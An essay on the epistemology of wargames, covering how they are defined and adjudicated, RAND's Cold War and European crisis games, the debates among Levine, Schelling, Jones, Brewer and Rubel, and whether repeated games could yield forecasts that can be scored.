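# What Wargames Can Establish: Generating Hypotheses or Forecasting Outcomes

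## What wargames are and what they are used for

A wargame is a representation of conflict or crisis in which the players' decisions change what happens next and no real forces take part. The modern form comes from Prussia, where Leopold von Reisswitz built the first one in 1811, according to the German armed forces' *Wargaming Handbook*. It was a table with a three-dimensional terrain map and pieces in regimental colours. In 1824 the chief of the Prussian General Staff saw a version of it and recommended it to the whole army, and other countries soon copied the technique. Today armed forces, ministries, businesses, emergency services and universities all run wargames. The U.S. Naval War College's gaming department alone takes on about forty game projects a year, according to Burns's *War Gamers' Handbook*.

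Every wargame produces a record of who decided what and how the game ended. It is hard to know what we can justifiably conclude from that record about the real world.

### One turn of a game

A wargame might start from an invented scenario in which Red, a coastal state, has announced that foreign tankers may no longer use the strait off its shore. Blue, a naval power, has two frigates nearby and an ally whose refinery will run out of crude oil in four days. Three officers play Blue in one room, three people who know Red's politics play Red in another, and an umpire goes between them. Each turn represents two days.

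Both teams write down their moves without seeing the other's. Blue sends two tankers through at night behind the frigates, with orders to fire only if fired upon. Red lays a few mines and broadcasts that it has done so. The next step is adjudication, which means deciding the results of the moves by rules, dice, a computer model or an umpire's judgment. The umpire's rules give a convoy in mined water a one-in-six chance of hitting a mine. The umpire rolls a one, which counts as a hit. Both teams learn that a tanker is on fire, and the second turn starts from there.

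After the last turn, everyone meets for a debrief. Red's players explain that they broadcast the minefield to give Blue a dignified excuse to turn back. Blue's players had thought the broadcast was a bluff. Playing the game once from start to finish is called a run.

The umpire could have used a different method. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) lists four methods of adjudication. Under rigid adjudication, the rules and the die decide the outcome. Under free adjudication, an experienced umpire judges whether the convoy gets through. Semi-rigid adjudication lets the umpire overrule the die, and in consensual adjudication the players and umpires agree on an outcome. The choice matters a good deal when analysts later interpret the game, because "the convoy hit a mine" might reflect Blue's decision, a number in a table, or what the umpire finds believable.

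### What is not a wargame

A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based game in which participants take roles and respond to an unfolding scenario, usually with few formal rules. In a tabletop version of the strait scenario, a facilitator might announce at eleven o'clock that a tanker has hit a mine, regardless of what Blue had done, and then ask each participant how they would respond.

Practitioners disagree about where tabletop exercises end and wargames begin. Sabin (2021), in *What Strategic Wargaming Can Teach Us*, reserves the word "wargame" for exercises in which groups play roles with conflicting objectives and adjudication carries the game through unscripted rounds. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, which is not an official NATO publication, counts a facilitator-led seminar with no formal adjudication as the least rigid kind of wargame. In Britain, the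 Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub's *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework* describes a spectrum from facilitated discussion through the tabletop exercise to the full adversarial wargame. The label on a report is therefore a poor guide to what took place. A better test is whether the players' decisions affected later events in the game.

A field exercise uses real ships, vehicles and crews, so it includes factors such as exhaustion, injury and lack of sleep, which the Bundeswehr lists among the limits of gaming. Exercises are also constrained by safety rules, real territorial boundaries and training objectives, which Burns points out don't restrict a wargame player's decisions. For example, a wargame can test how a frigate captain responds to mines in a busy strait, where an exercise could not safely lay live ones. NATO Allied Command Transformation observes that exercise organisers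 generally evaluate how well people follow plans and procedures, whereas a wargame player is free to abandon the plan.

The remaining neighbour is the computer simulation without players. A program could move both sides through the strait ten thousand times overnight. The Bundeswehr sets out the relation in layers. A model is a simplified representation of something, and a model examined over time is a simulation. Add at least two parties who behave as humans do and it becomes a simulation game; add a conflict and it is a wargame. A simulation can therefore sit inside a wargame as the umpire's calculator, but for NATO Allied Command Transformation a simulation in which software makes all the decisions is analysis, however useful. (By that rule a contest played entirely by language models is not a wargame, though researchers who stage such contests commonly use the word.)

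### How the handbooks describe the purpose

Official definitions of wargames have come to emphasise players' decisions. The US joint definition of 2006, which the Naval Postgraduate School reproduces in its glossary, describes a simulation of a military operation between opposing forces using "rules, data, and procedures", but doesn't mention decisions. NATO's older definition also left them out, so the UK Ministry of Defence instead defined a wargame as a model of warfare in which events "affect, and are affected by, the decisions made by the players". NATO's newer definition describes people making decisions and responding to the consequences in a "safe-to-fail" environment, where mistakes do no harm outside the game. The German definition is similar. Burns uses the 1990 definition by Peter Perla, the American who wrote *The Art of Wargaming*, which also includes the effect of players'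 decisions on events and expressly excludes the activities of actual forces.

The purposes the handbooks give for wargames look similar at first. The British handbook lists three: education and training, testing plans, and informing executive decisions. It also cites Francis McHugh, a gamer at the U.S. Naval War College, who advised in 1966 that a designer should pick one primary objective, either giving commanders experience of making decisions or giving them information for those decisions. NATO and the Bundeswehr use the same distinction for their main division, between learning (or educational) games and analytical ones. Burns, at the Naval War College, divides the games meant to give experience into educational games, which teach players something, and experiential games, which let them practise an activity, as when the staff of a mine warfare command rehearsed its own procedures. The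 U.S. Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015) gives the broadest description, calling wargames a tool for "exploring and informing human decision-making".

The word "analytical" causes confusion. The UK Ministry of Defence describes analytical games as "discovery" games, and its main example is the Western Approaches Tactical Unit, a Royal Navy team that gamed submarine attacks on convoys between 1942 and 1945. Players acting as escort commanders viewed the board through a restrictive screen, so they saw only what they would have seen at sea and the submarines' tracks stayed hidden. The first games led the team to suspect that U-boats were slipping in among the merchant ships and firing from there, instead of attacking from outside the convoy. Discovery here meant finding a new idea that could then be checked, and this one proved correct.

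Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, call this kind of work exploration and use "analysis" to mean collecting data to answer a specific question. They think people often confuse the two, and that most traditional defence gaming is exploration. Burns makes a related distinction within analytical gaming. In an inductive game, analysts start with no concept and look for patterns in the play afterwards, while in a deductive game they start with an idea and collect observations for or against it. So a sponsor who asks for "an analytical wargame" could be asking for a list of questions or for a test of an answer, and the designer can't tell which from the handbooks' main categories.

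Elizabeth Bartels, a game designer and researcher at RAND, the American policy research institute, offered a finer sorting in a 2020 dissertation, *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis*. It classifies policy games by the kind of information they produce, and has four types:

- System exploration games draw out what experts believe about how a problem works. In the strait, that might mean finding out that insurers matter more than frigates.
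- Alternative conditions games look at how decisions differ when circumstances differ, for instance with and without Red's broadcast.
- Innovation games are for inventing options. Someone proposes moving the oil by another route.
- Evaluation games judge an existing option, such as Blue's convoy plan, against some standard.

These uses call for different designs. A designer looking for new options wants loose rules and players who surprise each other. A designer comparing two conditions wants to hold everything else constant, so even a brilliant improvisation by the umpire partway through the game interferes with the comparison.

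### Why a session can work for one purpose and fail for another

Suppose the navy wanted its staff to practise rescuing a burning tanker, so the umpire decided the night before that a mine would go off whatever the players did. That is sensible for training. The session is also of some use for studying how Blue reacts to a loss, since the players still had to react. But it is worthless for estimating how often convoys get through, because the umpire chose the result.

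Replaying a game raises a similar difficulty. The Bundeswehr notes that players who already know the situation are no longer surprised by it and base their decisions on their first experience. This is the purpose of replaying a game in a classroom, where better decisions the second time are evidence of learning. But a researcher can't treat the second game as another independent observation of how people behave in an unfamiliar crisis.

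A business case from the British handbook shows that a wargame can be useful without being strong evidence about outcomes. FMC Corporation, a maker of armoured vehicles, commissioned a game about merging with a division of General Dynamics. The company's team couldn't reach a deal and came to prefer a different partner. The head of the company made them replay the game several times with different base assumptions, but the result stayed the same. When he asked why nobody had told him the idea was so dumb, one employee answered, "Because it was your idea, boss." The game clearly succeeded in getting the staff to speak, but it is much weaker evidence about how the merger would have turned out. Nothing in the account suggests that the players changed between games, so the repeated result may mostly reflect an opinion the staff already held.

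### What counts as a forecast

A forecast is a probability given to a defined event, such as a 70 per cent chance that a foreign tanker hits a mine in the strait before 1 March. People can score it once they know the outcome. They can't score "Tension in the strait is likely to rise", because it has no number and there is no agreed way to tell whether it came true.

The usual score is the one that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, write *p* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², and lower is better. If a tanker does hit a mine before March, the forecast above scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Had no tanker hit one, it would have scored 0.49. Someone who answers "50 per cent" to everything gets 0.25 every time, which makes a handy benchmark. (Brier's original version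 adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately, so its figures are twice as large.)

Squaring the error has a useful consequence. If the true chance of the event is *q*, the score a forecaster should expect from stating *p* is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term comes from uncertainty in the world, which the forecaster can't change. The first is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating and hedging both increase it. A single score is weak evidence of skill, since a bad forecaster can get lucky once. The average over many forecasts, all written down beforehand, is more informative.

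Hardly any famous "prediction" by a wargame meets this standard. On the morning of 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the US Joint Staff asked Mark Herman, who had designed a commercial board game called *Gulf Strike*, for a game of the crisis. Play began at three that afternoon. When planners used the game before the ground war, the whole war took two turns with almost no American losses, a result that put Herman at odds with the Army's analysts. The real ground campaign, the following February, lasted about a hundred hours with light American losses. The result is impressive, but it can't be scored as a forecast because the account of the game in the British handbook includes no probability, and a success picked out afterwards doesn't show how many other games were wrong.

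The handbooks caution against using wargames for prediction, though not consistently. The UK Ministry of Defence states that wargames "are not predictive" and that they can show something is plausible but can't definitively predict that it is probable. Yet it also says that using multiple games supports "more robust conclusions", and it credits the Western Approaches unit with having "successfully predicted" wolfpacks, the coordinated group attacks by German submarines, although these submarines were already hunting in packs in 1940, before the unit existed. NATO Allied Command Transformation repeats the British list of limitations with a small change, advising against using games "alone" to predict likely outcomes, which leaves room for combining them with other methods. The Bundeswehr warns against mistaking game results for predictions, yet asserts without argument that wargaming data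 "can be generalised", unlike data from case studies and survey experiments.

### Five kinds of claim

Much of this confusion comes from treating "what the game showed" as one kind of finding. There are at least five kinds, and the strait provides an example of each.

1. Something can happen. In one run, Blue's players took a genuine warning for a bluff. A single run is enough for this, provided the players and the rules were credible. A result used in this way, with no claim about how often, is a possibility demonstration.
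2. It happens by a certain mechanism. The convoy sailed on because Red meant the broadcast as a way out and Blue heard it as a bluff. Here the evidence is the players' reasoning, as notes and debriefs preserve it. The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargames at Stanford, puts the main value of games here: they can explain why and how an outcome came about, and they do not predict what will happen.
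3. One condition changes behaviour compared with another. Say forty teams play Blue, and chance decides which twenty of them hear a broadcast. Fifteen of the teams that hear it sail on, against eight of those that don't. A game built for such a comparison is an experimental wargame.
4. An outcome occurs at some rate inside the game. Fifteen teams in twenty is 75 per cent. That is a fact about those players under those rules.
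5. An outcome has some probability in the world. A real government in Blue's position would sail on with a probability of 75 per cent. This is a likelihood claim, and with a defined event and a date it becomes a forecast that somebody can score.

Even the modest claims require some inference from the game to the world. The single run shows only that three officers at a table misread a broadcast, and concluding that a cabinet could do the same takes some further judgment. Inferring a probability in the world from a rate in the game is a much larger step, and the rate and the probability are easy to confuse because both are given as percentages.

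Adjudication also distorts how often events occur in a game. Sabin describes how umpires who pick the most likely result at every stage, often to spare the players frustration, produce a course of events that is far too average. If a crisis contains ten moments, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of a nasty surprise, the chance of at least one surprise is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. An umpire who always picks the most likely result will never produce one. Other umpires choose the worst plausible outcome to test the players, which Sabin calls "satanic adjudication", and surprises then occur far too often. Either kind of game may serve its purpose very well, but the frequency of events in it is not evidence of how often they would happen in a real crisis.

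Practitioners have argued since the 1950s about how many of these claims a wargame can support. Many think it can only reveal possibilities, suggest mechanisms and raise better questions. Schwabe (1994), in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, written at RAND, held that gaming "is not a solution method" and that a good game increases understanding. Bartels, in *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), similarly advised sponsors to learn from games instead of trying to prove things with them, and to look elsewhere if they need a number. Others think these limits apply to games played once, with no comparison. Goldblum and Reddie accept that a one-shot game represents only "a" potential future, but hold that a statistical collection of repeated games might identify the most likely one. Both sides agree that a single run predicts nothing. They disagree about whether repetition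 and structure can ever justify inferring a real-world probability from how often something happens in the game, and about what would count as showing this.

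## The argument that games raise questions but cannot forecast

### Two Cold War games at RAND

In the mid-1950s, two divisions of RAND each built a game about the US-Soviet rivalry, and both called it the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a history of the two games in the *Texas National Security Review*, reconstructs them from RAND's archives.

The mathematicians Olaf Helmer, Alexander Mood and their colleagues went first, with a game in which players jointly managed nineteen countries with simple five-commodity economies. Over two weeks the players traded, formed alliances, paid for sabotage and moved armies, all under fixed rules. Helmer hoped to use the game to predict what a strategy would lead to, by having the American player stick to it while the others reacted as real countries would. He compared a player to "an analogue computer" that receives stimuli and puts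 out decisions. He thought political experts could help set up the model but should not use intuitive judgment once play began.

RAND's social scientists thought this was ridiculous. Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and two colleagues built their own version, in which players drew on their knowledge of a country's history, politics and culture and could try almost anything.

The two games ended very differently. In one play of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union began by using hydrogen bombs, and the player running an invented Middle East then occupied them both. The final play covered about two simulated years and ended in atomic war. In the social scientists' game, nobody used a nuclear weapon. W. P. Davison later recalled that its players found the responsibility exhausting, and that people who had demanded bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders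 they had criticised.

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the restraint to realism, which made players feel the weight of their decisions. That may be right, but the games also differed in many other ways. The mathematicians let players see one another's boards, and their rules made the damage from nuclear war predictable. An opening attack typically destroyed half of the target's capital and 30 per cent of its population, and a player could plan around those figures. Two games are not enough to show which of these differences mattered.

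Whatever its cause, the disagreement was a problem for anyone who wanted a forecast. An analyst who estimated the chance of nuclear war from the share of games that ended in one would have got a high number from one division and zero from the other. No nuclear war followed, which fits zero better but doesn't settle which estimate was closer, because no war would still have been the most likely result if the true chance had been 30 per cent.

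Robert Specht, another RAND mathematician, saw a trade-off behind this, in that a realistic game soon becomes too complicated to repeat, while a repeatable one leaves out too much. Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, later described the same trade-off as a pair of standard complaints. Critics called free-form games, which have open moves and improvised umpiring, unscientific because nobody could replicate them. The complaint about rigid games was that, although they could be replicated, players normally couldn't explore any branch the designer had left out.

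The social scientists' version was the one that spread, to universities and the State Department. It was still a novelty when Bloomfield (1959) remarked in *Political Gaming*, a paper for the U.S. Army War College, that grown men playing such games raised eyebrows. In the same year, after five years of developing the technique, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) wrote in *Some Observations on Political Gaming* that they thought it was good for education, finding problems for further research, and testing a strategy before real events test it.

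"Testing" a plan could mean looking for an adversary's reply that defeats it, or judging whether it would probably work. A single good reply is enough to show that the plan can fail. To judge whether it would probably work, the team would also need to know how likely a real adversary is to find and use that reply.

### Three invented crises in Europe

*Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) reports on three free-form games that RAND ran in a study for the US Air Force. All three concerned crises in Europe in the late 1960s. Blue played the United States, Red played the Soviet Union, and a team called Control umpired and played every other country.

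The North Flank game involved seventeen people and took two successive afternoons. Blue, which also represented Norway, and Red planned in separate rooms, then explained their plans in front of each other in a seminar, and Control decided what would have happened. The Central Front game took five mornings. The teams stayed apart, and each had a captain who could obtain a decision, usually by a vote. The South Flank game began as a quarrel between two smaller countries, and the teams met on alternate mornings over two weeks so that each could respond to the other. Blue now had a President and a Secretary of State in one section, and a Secretary of Defense and a Chief of Staff in another.

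Play followed much the same course each time. Blue was weaker locally and typically refused to negotiate until Red had restored the previous situation. Red matched whatever Blue did. Blue took small steps at first, decided that they were useless, and then took much larger ones.

Averch and Lavin attributed much of this escalation to the rules. The teams could communicate only through formal notes and "hot-line" messages, which Control screened. They had no ambassadors to talk privately and no agents whose words a government could later disown. As a result, sending a diplomatic note without a military move tended to look weak, as did trying to calm things down by waiting. Averch and Lavin knew of no historical crisis in which the Soviet Union had persisted as Red did. But they thought a real crisis might escalate just as far, though perhaps more slowly, because both powers had so much prestige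 at stake in Europe.

The South Flank game shows how far Control could determine the ending. Control told Blue that an important smaller country had not answered Blue's note, and told Red that the same country was wavering. Red took this badly and signalled that it was ready to accept Blue's terms. The crisis could have ended there, but Control had the smaller country act in a way that kept the exercise going. Anyone who later counted the game as a case of escalation would be counting a result that came partly from Control's wish to prolong the game.

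Averch and Lavin concluded that these games "do not serve predictive purposes". They recommended using them to identify what needed research and to generate hypotheses for other methods to test. They also thought they could generalise about behaviour because similar moves had appeared in all three games. This is weaker support than it seems, because some of the same people played in all three and all three shared the defect of restricted communications, either of which could easily have produced the similar moves.

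### Levine, Schelling and Jones

The same year, three people at RAND argued about whether crisis games were worth doing. Robert Levine, who took part in the European study, had doubts. The economist Thomas Schelling defended the games, as did William Jones, who had designed the procedures for all three games. Their papers circulated as drafts in the internal mail, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). In 1991, Levine thought the issues still mattered and published the whole exchange in *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

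Levine's first worry was psychological: people who spend a week playing out one plausible scenario may come to think it probable only because they have experienced it and not the alternatives. Officials would then change their expectations without any evidence to justify the change.

Levine also objected that games consist of "ersatz history" and "ersatz people". The scenario departs from actual events, and the players don't resemble the leaders they play. He thought the resulting biases damaged games even as a source of hypotheses, which goes further than denying that games can forecast. If the players and situation are wrong, the game may raise the wrong questions, and other researchers will then spend their time on them.

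Levine's remaining objection was that if somebody words a game result so that it could pass for a confirmed policy conclusion, there is a substantial chance that people will read it as one. Averch and Lavin's own report is a fair example. After stating that crisis games are poor at prediction, and doubtful even as a source of conclusions about crises, they tell the Air Force that the games "consistently suggested" the importance of expanding local forces quickly. They then list needs, including stocks of heavy equipment in strategic places. These may have been excellent ideas, but a planner in a hurry would probably remember them without the warning.

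Schelling replied by narrowing what counts as a game. He required at least two separate centres of decision, none privy to another's planning, information or choices. Under those conditions people misread signals, bluff, bargain and intimidate one another, and neither one person thinking alone nor a team working together can reproduce this. But the definition excludes much of what RAND and others called games, including the North Flank seminar, in which each side heard the other's plans. Averch and Lavin had also come to regard this sharing of plans as a defect.

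His best argument, I think many readers would agree, is about a puzzle picture.

Someone who draws a picture with a face hidden in it can't judge how hard the face is to find, because they already know where it is. The only way to learn is to show the picture to someone else. Similarly, a planner who has built a signal into a military move can't tell whether an adversary would notice it. Testing the signal on other people in a game does more than produce a new idea, because it measures whether they notice it. With one player the measurement is crude, and even with twenty it covers only those players, not the Soviet leadership.

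Jones addressed "ersatz history". He argued that designers could get plausible scenarios for three or four years ahead by starting from the day's newspapers and adding only the next generation of equipment. He correctly expected the Arab-Israeli dispute to be alive in 1970 and the Greek-Turkish dispute over Cyprus to persist. But he got those forecasts from the newspapers before anyone played a game, so they support his choice of scenarios and provide little evidence of what a game adds.

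Jones did not think such games were perfect for deciding what forces and weapons the country would need. But he thought he could name worse procedures, such as refighting the last war, and that no other method gave him even this limited confidence. Two decades later, *On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones, 1985) was similarly modest, treating the free-form game as an organised way to examine certain problems.

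Levine's worry about vividness and Schelling's case for separated teams can both be correct. Blue might discover in a game a real danger it had overlooked, and then come away far too sure that the danger will occur. Neither Schelling's argument nor Jones's depends on games being able to forecast outcomes.

### The list that nobody can write

Schelling returned to the subject in 1987, in a chapter called "The Role of War Games and Exercises". Lytwyn, in *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming*, quotes its description of games as a way to "think through critical details under hypothetical circumstances". Schelling also argued in the chapter that people, however careful or imaginative, can't list the things that would never occur to them. This has become the standard defence of gaming.

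The logic is hard to fault, since anything people write on such a list has already occurred to them. But the case for wargames requires two more things to be true. The opposing players must think of things that the planner would not, which is less likely if everyone on both teams comes from the same institute. A game must also be better at this than cheaper methods, such as handing the plan to a hostile colleague. Schelling's earlier point about separated teams helps support the second claim, because a colleague who reads the whole plan can't misunderstand it in the way an adversary would. Whether players actually leave with ideas they didn't bring has to be measured.

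The argument has no bearing on probability. In the strait example, suppose Red lays no mines but offers safe passage to any tanker that pays a toll, and the shipowners pay. Blue's officers had planned for mines, missiles and small boats, and their frigates can do little about a toll. They have learned something valuable and should add a toll to their list of what Red might do, but the game gives them no reason to put its probability at 2 per cent rather than 40.

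Discovery can still help a forecaster indirectly. Suppose that before the game Blue's analyst had divided 100 per cent among mines, missiles and small boats. That forecast gave a toll no chance, presumably unintentionally. After the game the analyst has to move some probability from those three to the toll. The new forecast may be better, but the toll's probability comes from the analyst's judgment or from evidence of Red's past behaviour.

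### Brewer on planning and forecasting

*Gaming* (Brewer, 1974), written at RAND for a conference on forecasting in international relations, uses a distinction that Garry Brewer's collaborator Martin Shubik drew between forecasting and contingency planning. A forecaster wants to be accurate and may not care whether the forecast is useful, while a planner wants to be ready and so may spend a week on an unlikely event that would be disastrous. Games mostly serve planners, so the strait game may concentrate on mines only because the navy fears them.

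Brewer's view of forecasting with games is less dismissive than the usual summary, "games don't predict". A game may reveal a great deal about the relative importance of events, how they might interact, and "a range of feasible and probable outcomes". It generally cannot identify the single most likely outcome, with its exact time and magnitude. He thought anyone who wants such an estimate should use several methods, possibly supplemented by gaming.

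Part of Brewer's case against forecasting is that the key elements of an international crisis may never recur in the same combination. Governments also act on what they expect, and their policies can change what happens. He therefore treated projection as a set of conditional answers about what might happen if nobody intervenes, if governments try various plausible interventions, and if they settle on one.

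The games of the period also had faults. Designers liked to give both sides matching forces, but Brewer pointed out that a Soviet division withdrawn from Poland only crosses a border, while an American one withdrawn from West Germany ends up about 4,000 miles away. Designers often simplified slow and stubborn institutions, which made future performance look far too good. They also preferred things they could count. Brewer and Shubik had surveyed 132 models, simulations and games in the Defense Department's active inventory at the end of 1971 and found just one whose main purpose was political and diplomatic.

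Brewer did not give enough support for the word "probable" in his range. A good game can show that an outcome is feasible, but calling it probable is a claim about likelihood, which needs a number. For a range, the analyst could state limits that, over many games, should contain the real outcome about 80 per cent of the time.

Brewer calls the demand for strict empirical validation "somewhat out of place", since the purpose of games is to explore contingencies, but he later recommends comparing old games with what happened, to expose bad assumptions and to sort good forecasters from bad ones. The second suggestion seems better, at least for any game whose results somebody describes as probable. The comparison would have to include failures too. Brewer mentions a scenario about Israel, covering 1968 to 1973, that was strikingly accurate in "calling the shots". Like the *Gulf Strike* result,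 this success was picked out afterwards, and it came from a written scenario rather than a game.

### Rubel and "valid-looking garbage"

Thirty-two years later Robert Rubel, a former naval aviator who chaired the wargaming department at the Naval War College, asked what kind of knowledge a game produces. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) treats knowledge as valid if it corresponds to the real environment well enough to help solve a problem. Game results are at best "indicative". They can point to possibilities and to some potential causes and effects, but someone must then judge whether these hold outside the game.

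Rubel supports this with a scale John Hanley devised in a 1991 dissertation to sort problems by what people don't know about them. A submarine hunter may not know where the submarine is, but may know the odds for each patch of sea. In another case, the starting position is clear but the result of each shot depends on chance. With an opponent, the result also depends on someone else's free choices. At the far end is what Hanley calls structural indeterminacy, where people understand important parts of the problem too poorly to define it in any of the other ways. Rubel puts war in general there. He argues that a loosely structured problem calls for a loosely structured tool, and that the answers will also be loose.

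Some of what people learn in games is much more certain than that. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that federal help would not arrive unless the agency formally requested it. This was a fact about federal procedure that was also true outside the game.

A worthless game result can look as convincing as a sound one. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, Blue's commanders had to act very fast at the start of a war to avoid catastrophic losses. A small group of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them for quick, aggressive decisions. Blue struck first and won decisively, and the assessment afterwards praised fast, networked command. Rubel, who watched the game, thought the play of the national leadership was too unrealistic to support that conclusion, since the speed had come from the directors.

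Rubel calls defects that corrupt cause and effect in this way "game artifacts". Some are errors, such as an umpire reading from the wrong weapons table. Others come from the players, who tend to be more aggressive than real commanders because nobody will die and they don't have to plan for anything after the last move.

Dice rolls can also produce an unrepresentative result. In a student game at the college, a small Red force crushed a larger Blue fleet, and a Blue player complained that this was "a dice game, not a capabilities game". Red needed a one or a two on a ten-sided die to score a hit, and it rolled five hits in a row, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about three in ten thousand. Rubel adds that the real factors those rolls represent, such as crew errors and brilliant manoeuvres, would be even less likely to line up this way. Playing the game a hundred or a thousand times would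 show how unusual the result was, but most wargames are played only once.

Rubel argues that how much a game's ending means depends on how the game was adjudicated. If the adjudication was rigid and the rules were realistic, analysts can usefully work backwards from the result to look for reasons for it. Under free adjudication, Control often decides where the game has to go next and then works out what must have happened to get there, so the ending can't show "who would win".

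Rubel also distrusts counting how often a result recurs across different games. If two games both end with several littoral combat ships sunk, that may not show that the ships are vulnerable, because the umpires in one game may have sunk them on purpose to see how the staff handled the reports. A military organisation once built a system that gave a finding more weight the more often it turned up. Rubel points out that the system mostly collected the opinions of senior experts, and that the same experts tended to attend game after game.

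The Japanese navy's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in 1942 shows how a game can be useful without any tallying of outcomes. Historians often mock the umpires for refloating a carrier that American bombers had sunk. Rubel defends them because a lucky roll had given a hit to a type of bomber that rarely hit ships. He thinks the real failure was that the planners appear to have ignored a question someone asked during the game, about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese force while it was attacking Midway. American carriers later did that. The planners could have seen that more searches in that direction were worthwhile without knowing the probability of an ambush.

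### What repetition could fix

These writers often put their objections together under the single heading that games don't predict. The objections have different force, and a little arithmetic separates them. Let *r* be the chance that an event happens in one run of a game, and *q* the chance that it happens in the world in the same situation. Someone plays *n* independent runs and offers the share in which the event occurred as a forecast. On average, the squared distance between that forecast and *q* is

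(*r* − *q*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*.

The second term is due to chance and shrinks with more runs. The first is due to the gap between the game and the world, which more runs do not reduce. If Blue sails on in 75 per cent of runs, but a real government would do so 40 per cent of the time, the expression comes to 0.31 with one run, 0.13 with twenty, and still 0.12 with a thousand. An analyst who skipped the game and estimated 50 per cent would have scored 0.01.

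Freak dice rolls, an odd mix of players and an umpire's whim are all matters of luck. They are good reasons to reject a forecast from a single free-form run, but not one drawn from many runs of the same game under fixed rules. Designers who build games to be played many times, as War on the Rocks describes, can therefore answer these objections. Rubel partly accepts this answer. He counts the results of simple games run many times as valid statistical data when the subject is how staffs communicate, because the communication in those games is real and only the war is simulated.

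The gap term covers Levine's ersatz people, the screened messages in the European games, the mathematicians' price list for hydrogen bombs and the lack of a tomorrow in games. Repetition can make these faults worse, because people trust a result that keeps recurring even when it is wrong. The faults mean that nobody knows how much *r* and *q* differ until they compare games with events, but they don't prove that the difference is large. If the comparison showed a consistent bias, an analyst could correct for it.

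The choice of scenario creates a separate problem, because *q* is only the chance of an outcome once a crisis has begun in a particular way. A participant in the games of the early 1960s told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that the object was to put teams in circumstances where they would have to act fairly aggressively. Even a perfect game of such a crisis would not show how often it arises. If the crisis has a 5 per cent chance of starting, and a 40 per cent chance of ending in war once started, it contributes 2 percentage points to the risk of war. Reading the 40 per cent as the risk of war is the mistake Levine feared.

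The broadest objections are that every crisis is unique, that friction upsets the best plans and that policy changes the future it responds to. These objections apply to any method of forecasting international events, including Jones's use of newspapers. They make detailed forecasts hard and rule out certainty. Rubel says a game "can never be truly predictive" because right decisions don't guarantee success, but a forecaster who gives an outcome a 40 per cent chance has already allowed for that uncertainty.

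So the theoretical case doesn't rule out forecasts from repeated games, but it gives no reason to trust a forecast that nobody has checked. Brewer saw no reason why researchers couldn't routinely compare games with events. In 2006 Rubel still found no accepted criteria for telling a sound game from a fatally flawed one.

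## Whether players learn anything they did not already believe

Schelling's argument that people can't list what would never occur to them explains how a game might surprise its players, but it doesn't show that games do. A sceptic can reply that everything in a game comes from its designers and players, so at least one of them must already have had any idea that players take from it. For example, a team that concludes that minesweepers matter may have done so because the organisers invited a minesweeping officer.

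Some of the players' own testimony supports the doubt that wargames teach players anything they did not already believe. MIT ran nine political-military games between 1958 and 1964 for officials, officers and academics. Barringer and Whaley (1965), in *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, surveyed all 148 senior players. Of the 82 who replied, 57 said they had learned something. Of the 25 interviewed in person, 18 could name something striking they had learned about policy. Yet Barringer and Whaley concluded that the games had mostly been "sensitizing" players, making them more alert to things they already knew. What players got out of a game depended on what they had been thinking about when they arrived. Academics, for instance, rated games highest for teaching, while State Department staff, only five of whom gave ratings, rated them highest for planning policy.

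In *Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (2009), Downes-Martin, a professor at the Naval War College, sets a stricter standard. He holds that a discovery game should reveal something about human decisions that the sponsor could not learn "just by asking a bunch of senior officers". If interviews would be enough, the sponsor should use them, because they cost far less than a game. Comparing a game with interviews is a useful test, since almost any game will teach a sponsor more than doing nothing.

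### What people mean by an insight

Players who report an insight may have found a fact that was new to everyone present, or heard one that only one player knew, such as the rule about requesting federal help in Rubel's homeland security game. They may have worked out a new consequence of facts they already knew. Or they may only feel surer of something they believed before.

The sceptic and the enthusiast both have a point when players work out a consequence of what they already know. Suppose that in the strait game Blue's legal adviser knows that the frigates can't fire first unless the defence ministry signs an order, a liaison officer knows that the ministry is closed on Saturdays, and the intelligence officer knows that Red will attack on a Saturday. None of them has any reason to mention this to the others. On the Saturday turn, Blue's commander asks for permission to fire, the adviser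 explains that the ministry has to sign, and the liaison officer points out that it's closed.

All three have learned something important. But anyone who saw the three facts together could have deduced the problem without a game, and nobody in the game observed the ministry. If the liaison officer's information is out of date and the ministry now keeps a duty officer at weekends, the discovery is false. The same people could play many more times without noticing the mistake, but a phone call to the ministry would correct it.

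The conclusion is also less certain than any of the facts behind it. If each officer is 90 per cent sure, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. Without independence, it could be as low as 70 per cent, if no two of them are ever wrong together. Players who have just watched the plan collapse may well feel surer than that.

Separate interviews probably would not have revealed the problem to the sponsor, since an interviewer would need to suspect it already to ask about weekend opening hours. A meeting of all three officers would have had a better chance. Thomas Nagle, a retired Army strategist, argues in War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames* that a leader learns most from advisers who have different information and different biases and who argue in front of the leader. Nagle thinks wargames are an ideal place for such arguments.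 But his reasoning comes from research on how executives and presidents take advice, which doesn't involve games, so the benefit may come from the argument and not from the play.

Players can bring in outside evidence if they have time to look for it. Nagle describes a game that the UK Fight Club, a wargaming organisation, ran for 60 people over six weeks, in which teams researched articles to inform their moves. The game gave them a reason to read, but any new evidence they found that way came from the articles.

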